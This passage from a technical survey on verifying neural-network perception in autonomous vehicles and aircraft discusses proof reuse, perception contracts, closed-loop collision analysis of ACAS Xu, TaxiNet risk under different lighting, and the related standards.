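Some warnings will come from ordinary images that the training data lacked. The engineer then wants to widen the ranges to include them, but the old proof covers only the old ranges. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, studied how much of the proof the engineer can reuse.

Their main idea is to store the ranges that the first proof established after each layer. If the features from the wider box still fall within the stored ranges after two layers, everything from there on is already proved. In their example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a later neuron computes

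n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃),

where n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) and n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Interval bounds limit n₁ and n₂ to 3 each, so the first proof stored an upper limit of 12 for n₄. When the inputs may go up to 1.1, the same method gives 12.4, which exceeds the stored limit. But n₁ and n₂ can't both be large at once, and an exact solver finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2. The rest of the old proof therefore still applies.

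Another shortcut uses a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 100 times the distance between two inputs, and every new input lies within 0.02 of the old box. Each new output is then within 2 of some output from the old box. If the old proof showed that those outputs lie between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10, which meets a requirement of −10 to 10.

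Cheng and Yan tried the method on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network reads a 224-by-224-pixel image and proposes a waypoint. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, recorded the ranges of values there, and widened them whenever an image from the track produced values outside them. In four cases, proving the property again took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. When they also retrained the later layers, the new proof took between 4% and 38%, counting only the slowest part because the parts can run in parallel. If none of the shortcuts works, the verifier may have to start over.

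They left the convolution layers unchanged during retraining, so the recorded features kept their meaning. If engineers retrain those layers too, they have to record new ranges. If they use a classifier such as h, they also have to retrain it and re-estimate γ. Even without retraining, they need to check whether h recognises the newly admitted images, because widening the box doesn't make h more accurate.

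The engineer also has to decide whether each warning justifies a wider range. Cheng and colleagues note that a feature outside its range may mean that the data has a gap or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for. Widening is right only in the first case, and even then one unusual image extends a feature's range for every combination with the other features. If the engineer widens the box after every warning, the monitor will give fewer warnings, but the box may grow until the proof fails.

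## Whether a restricted input domain can describe a safe operating state

Suppose a lane-keeping car passes all the checks described so far, so a verifier has proved the property over a restricted set of images and the monitor gives no warning. The manufacturer can't yet conclude that the car is in a safe operating state, meaning that it will stay in its lane for as long as the stated conditions hold. That conclusion depends on the positions the car will reach, and the proof covers only images.

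It helps to keep three sets apart:

- V, the verified inputs, which are the images for which a verifier has proved that the network's output is acceptable;
- C, the operating conditions, such as the permitted ranges of light, weather and wind;
- K, the safe states, which are the positions, headings and speeds from which the car stays within its limits.

Let h(s, ξ) again be the picture that the camera delivers in state s under conditions ξ. A proof over V supports the claim that K is safe only under three conditions:

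- coverage: for every s in K and every ξ in C, the picture h(s, ξ) lies in V;
- warning: if the conditions leave C or a picture falls outside V, the system notices in time to do something safe;
- motion: from every state in K, every output that the postcondition allows leads to another state in K.

The neighbourhoods, simulators and generators in the earlier sections are meant to cover the possible inputs, and feature monitors are meant to give warnings. None of them accounts for motion, because a query about a single image doesn't include the car's next position.

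In *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset for vision-based landing, the operational design domain fixes C and part of K. It covers the type of runway, the time of day, the weather and the geometry of the approach. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold and at most 3 degrees to either side. In the last 2,500 metres, its nose may point up to 18.5 degrees off the runway's direction. Developers can use these ranges to decide which pictures to collect. But the ranges also include an aircraft 280 metres out, almost 15 metres off the centreline and with its nose 18 degrees off. Whether that aircraft can still land depends on how it moves.

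### One network proof in two winds

Take a lane 3.6 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, so that the car touches a marking when its offset d from the lane centre reaches 0.9 metres. At each step the controller corrects by a fifth of the network's estimate of d, and the wind pushes the car sideways by w:

d′ = d − 0.2 · (estimate) + w.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the estimate is within 0.5 metres of d for every picture the camera can deliver while |d| ≤ 0.9 metres. This grants full coverage, which no method described so far achieves for a real camera. If e is the error, the estimate is d + e and the next offset is 0.8d − 0.2e + w, so

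|d′| ≤ 0.8|d| + 0.1 + |w|.

In a light wind, with |w| ≤ 0.05, a car within 0.75 metres of the centre is still within 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75 metres after the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the car never leaves that interval. A car that starts 0.9 metres from the centre is within 0.87 metres of it one step later.

If the wind pushes the car by 0.1 metres at every step and the network underestimates the offset by the full 0.5 metres each time, then d′ = 0.8d + 0.2. A car that starts in the centre moves to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 metres, continues towards 1.0, and crosses the marking at the eleventh step. The same eventually happens from every other starting offset in the lane, so the proof doesn't establish that any state is safe. Past 0.9 metres, the car is also outside the domain of the network proof, so the 0.5-metre bound no longer applies.

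The network, the pictures and the proof are identical in the two cases. A camera doesn't see the wind, so no restriction on pixels or features could have separated them. The engineer has to restrict something else. An interval |d| ≤ D is kept whenever D is at least 0.5 + 5|w|, so with D = 0.9 the car is safe in any wind that pushes it by at most 0.08 metres per step. The other remedy is to change the controller. If it corrected by half the estimate instead of a fifth, the car would stay within 0.7 metres even in the strong wind, with the same network and the same proof. (In a real car, delays in the steering limit how hard the controller can correct.)

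Coverage and warning matter just as much. Suppose the network mistakes the neighbouring lane for the car's own in one frame, so its estimate is off by 3.6 metres. That error can move the car by 0.72 metres. If the monitor catches it, the car can ignore the estimate and hold the wheel straight, so that only the wind moves it. In the light wind, a car at 0.75 metres then reaches the marking after three steps. That is 0.3 seconds at ten steps per second, so the warning would not come in time for a driver who is looking elsewhere to take over.

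### Collisions among aircraft with perfect sensors

ACAS Xu can be used to test the motion condition alone. Its networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so coverage isn't a problem if the sensors are perfect. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used closed-loop analysis, which follows the networks and the aircraft together from step to step. They chose assumptions that favour the system: no sensor noise, advice followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

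They first rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. This leaves finitely many inputs, so a program can run the networks on each one. The program then worked backwards from all possible collisions, which it divided into 1,267,200 cases. For each case, it computed the states from which the aircraft could have arrived one second earlier, kept those in which the networks give the advice needed to get there, and repeated the step. A case is harmless if the program runs out of earlier states. If the program gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a normal encounter to a collision.

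It usually found one in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths without the rounding, the original networks also produced collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, and Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the collision.

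This is consistent with the proofs about single decisions. One of the original properties requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property in every such encounter and still produce a sequence of turns that ends in a collision.

Restricting the operating conditions produced a safe domain in units that a pilot can read. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Between 950 and 1,000 it found one, and with the original networks the aircraft collided at 964 feet per second. However, the safe range excludes nearly all unmanned aircraft, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour. The networks were built for speeds starting at 100 feet per second. The proof also covers only the version that rounds its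 inputs, so a manufacturer would have to install the rounding as well.

In 150 million random simulations of encounters at constant vertical separation, no collision occurred with the ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the simulations produced no collisions above 343 feet per second, while the search found one at 964. An engineer who relied on these simulations to set a minimum speed of 500 feet per second would have left collisions inside the operating domain.

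### Contracts about the estimate

With a camera, the engineer can try to keep the analysis of motion and avoid the pixels. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, survey the ways of doing this. One is the perception contract, a relation M between the true state s and the state that the network estimates from the picture. The argument then has two steps:

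1. Conformance: show that the true state and the estimate satisfy M under all the operating conditions.
2. Correctness: replace the camera and the network by M, allow the estimate to take any value that M permits, and prove that the system stays within its limits.

In the lane example, M is |estimate − d| ≤ 0.5, and the correctness step took one line of arithmetic and involved no images. This step is harder for real vehicles, but engineers can use decades of work on control systems that contain no neural network.

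The difficulty of images returns in the conformance step. M refers to the true state, so it is not a property of the network's inputs and outputs, and Mitra and colleagues conclude that a network verifier can't prove it. This is a little too strong, since Yang and Rinard proved such a relation for their road drawn by formula. For a real camera, engineers test conformance on pictures with known positions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also relies on data for this step, because perception depends on the surroundings in complicated ways.

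A contract need not allow the same error everywhere, and a varying bound can prove much more. In the strong wind, the car stays in its lane if 0.8|d| + 0.2|e| + 0.1 ≤ 0.9 at every step, which means

|e| ≤ 4 − 4|d|.

A car at the lane centre stays within the markings after a single error of 4 metres, but at 0.9 metres from the centre the error can be at most 0.4 metres. The verified bound of 0.5 metres is therefore small enough up to an offset of 0.875 metres, and the safety argument fails only because of the last 2.5 centimetres on each side. If the developers could improve the network there, the same car would be safe in the strong wind. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that derive such requirements automatically from the rest of the system, before anyone has chosen a network.

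The contract M can't also serve as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever an estimate violates it, because the car doesn't know its true offset. An estimate of 0.3 metres is compatible with every offset between −0.2 and 0.8 metres. However, the system can compute this range and choose a correction that is safe throughout it. The survey reports that researchers have used this inverse of the contract to recover from bad estimates.

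### Which light is safe for landing

An engineer who does not know the operating conditions in advance can start with a wide set of conditions and shrink it until the safety proof succeeds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Refining Perception Contracts* for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds certain points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a sequence of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, and must abort the landing if it leaves them.

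They varied the strength of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 and the angle of the sun, which they modelled as a spotlight, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The procedure goes like this:

1. Sample about 40,000 combinations of aircraft state and light, and record the estimates.
2. Fit a contract to them. For each true state it gives a centre and a radius, with the radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
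3. Compute every state that the aircraft can reach if the estimates obey the contract.
4. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, split the set of starting positions, drop the light conditions with the worst estimates, and fit a new contract.
5. Stop when all reachable states lie inside the boxes, or when some group of starting positions leads entirely outside them.

To be sure of finishing, the procedure always keeps one light condition in which the aircraft is known to land safely.

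The procedure reached a proof after 12 rounds. It removed much of the ambient light range below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also removed a patch of nearly normal light in which the sun, at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, made the runway too bright for the network. At the same sun angles, dim ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6 was acceptable because the sun made up for it. An operating domain written as one range for ambient light and one for sun angle would either include the glare or exclude much usable light.

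Conditions such as the sun's angle and brightness are much easier to check in flight than whether an image belongs to a specified set. A clock and a map give the sun's angle, and a light meter can measure brightness, so neither check depends on the network.

The correctness proof assumes that every estimate obeys the contract, but only 92.4% of the samples did. In 30 simulated landings within the approved light, 98.6% did, which leaves about 410 violations, or 14 per landing on average. The proof's premise was therefore false in at least some of these landings, yet all 30 stayed inside the boxes, and only one left the computed set of reachable states. The design evidently has some margin for occasional bad estimates, but the proof doesn't show how much. The 30 successes alone show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than one landing in ten fails.

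The simulations supported the boundary that the search found. Of ten landings simulated in the rejected light, eight left the boxes. With a wider range of starting heights and distances, the procedure reported a group of starts and light conditions that leads to failure, and all 30 simulations from that group failed. Li and colleagues repeated the study with a racing drone that flies through gates in fog and changing light. Only 72.4% of the samples in the drone study satisfied the contract. All 20 flights inside the approved conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

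All of this work was done in simulation. Li and colleagues point out that the conformance figures hold only if the states and conditions in operation follow the same distribution as those they sampled.

### Taxiing in bright and dark conditions

If a contract holds for only 92% of the estimates, one can try to put the other 8% into the analysis. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and how far its heading is off. On bright pictures it got the heading right 91.25% of the time, and on dark ones 53.87%. (The analysis divides positions and headings into a few classes, so an estimate is either right or wrong.)

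For each true state, they counted how often the network reports each possible estimate, separately for bright and dark pictures. They treated these shares as probabilities. Combined with the controller and the aircraft's motion, this gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The table gives the highest probability over 40 steps for three kinds of start, each of which the aircraft meets with a probability of at least 90%:

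| Light in the first and last 20 steps | On the centreline, heading straight | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| mixed at random | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The last row pools all the pictures, as earlier work had done, and gives a single figure of 30.7%. But the system is ten times better than that in good light and almost twice as bad in poor light, so restricting operation to bright conditions is worthwhile.

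But the first row also shows that a set of conditions does not define a set of safe states. With the same light and network, the risk rises from 3.0% to 21.5% when the aircraft starts on the far right. Even 3% is a lot for 40 steps of taxiing. Watson and colleagues also prove that, for longer journeys, if each stretch has a risk of at most ε and ends in a condition where the same bound applies, then k stretches in any order have a total risk of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1% and 50 stretches, that bound is 39%.

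The Markov chain draws each estimate independently of the last error, but glare or a worn marking can cause errors for many frames in a row, and this difference may matter a great deal. In the lane example with the strong wind, suppose the error is 0.5 metres in one direction or the other with equal chance. The probability that a car starting in the centre crosses the marking at the eleventh step is 1 in 2,048 if the direction is drawn anew at each step, but one half if the first draw persists. The error statistics on a set of separate pictures would be the same in both cases.

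Other work explicitly gives up full coverage. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) computes sets that contain the system's future states with high confidence, for random starting states and random noise. It takes this approach because, according to the paper, a noise bound chosen by hand can't provide a formal guarantee.

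### Pictures inside the loop

A third approach follows the images through the whole loop. In one method from the survey by Mitra and colleagues, the scene is made of triangles and the camera is a simple pinhole. Because a digital image has finitely many pixels, a program can split the possible camera positions into small regions within which the image is identical. It then runs the network once for each image and moves each region forward according to the network's output. Coverage is exact for the drawn scene. The largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour.

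Learned generators can also replace the camera, as in the taxiing benchmark described earlier. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* applies this idea to emergency braking. It divides the starting states into cells and tries to settle each one by either proving that the car brakes safely or finding a run that fails. If one run in a cell fails, the whole cell counts as unsafe, so the map of safe states is conservative. With an existing generator for grey pictures, the method settled every cell, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space unsettled. With colour pictures and a new generator, it settled more than 80%.

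The new generator's latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting, so a range for them is a range of operating conditions. The analysis lets these quantities take any permitted value at every step. It therefore covers persistent glare, which the Markov chain for taxiing did not, as well as flicker that would not occur under a real sky. No published work comes closer to combining V, C and K in one proof. According to the paper, the guarantee applies to the real car only to the extent that the generator accurately models the real camera.

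### What regulators and standards ask for

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated vehicles, sorts the elements of the operating domain into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A manufacturer who follows the standard writes down C, but anyone who wants to run a verifier still has to turn C into a set of images.

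ISO/IEC 24029-2, from the same year, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Robustness in this sense belongs to V, so the two standards can be connected only if someone supplies the missing link between conditions and images. In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning.

According to Elboher and colleagues, who assessed the Airbus runway network, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects formal verification to become one way of showing compliance, both during training and when the network is built into a larger system. EASA also considers present methods limited in the size of network they can handle and the properties they can express, and it wants more general guarantees of a network's stability. That seems right, although stability alone doesn't make a network safe, since a perfectly stable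 network can still steer a car out of its lane.

In an approval, a proof about a network would normally be one item in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence about the parts to a claim about the whole system. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss build such a case for a driving function without any network proof in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). Their program sorts driving situations by weather, scene, time of day and picture quality into groups such as "clear, city street, daytime", and counts how often the perception system errs in each group. Engineers can read these groups, approve the reliable ones as operating conditions, and use the same rules to trigger a warning when the car leaves them. Each count comes from a limited sample, so the method adds a margin for sampling error.

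Salvi and colleagues also distinguish perception errors from hazards. Missing a car 200 metres ahead and missing one 10 metres ahead are both errors, and only the state of the vehicle determines whether either is a hazard.

### For and against restricting the domain

Engineers restrict the operating conditions of other machines, and the results above suggest that this works for vision too. Good light reduced the taxiing risk by a factor of ten. The landing system succeeded in every simulation within the approved lighting conditions and failed in most of those outside them. Each restriction was on a physical condition that people can measure and discuss, and its meaning would still be clear after a developer retrained the network.

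Closing the loop also makes coverage easier. A network for the car in the light wind never has to process images taken from the hard shoulder, because the car never gets there. The engineer needs the network's accuracy to know where the car will go, but Li and colleagues show that an argument by induction avoids circularity. The engineer assumes a rough range of states, such as |d| ≤ 0.9, establishes the error bound for that range, and then proves that a car that starts inside the range never leaves it.

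There are still serious objections to restricting the input domain. Mitra and colleagues warn that guarantees built on recorded data hold only while the system stays within a narrow operating domain, and that labelled data are cheap in simulation but expensive on the road. A restriction can also be so tight that nothing useful remains, as with the drone that must fly at 1,100 kilometres per hour. Some conditions are also hard to observe during operation. The survey describes a method that learns to predict from measurable conditions whether a vehicle is still inside its domain, but the prediction can be wrong.

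A restricted set of images can't describe a safe operating state by itself, because a car can be safe or unsafe depending on the wind while its camera produces the same images. The description has to start with the physical states and conditions, which determine the set of images through the camera. A proof over that set can then supply the error bound needed to analyze the car's motion, provided there is good evidence that the set covers the images the camera would produce in those states and conditions.

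The biggest question this evidence leaves open is what happens at the edge of the domain. An aircraft that taxis from bright into dark conditions halfway through has a 32% risk of straying from the centreline, compared with 3% if the light stays bright. It starts within its operating domain, in a good position, with a network that works well in that light. To count that starting state as safe, its designers would have to show that the aircraft can stop, or hand over to something that doesn't need the camera, before steering by dark images takes it too far off course.
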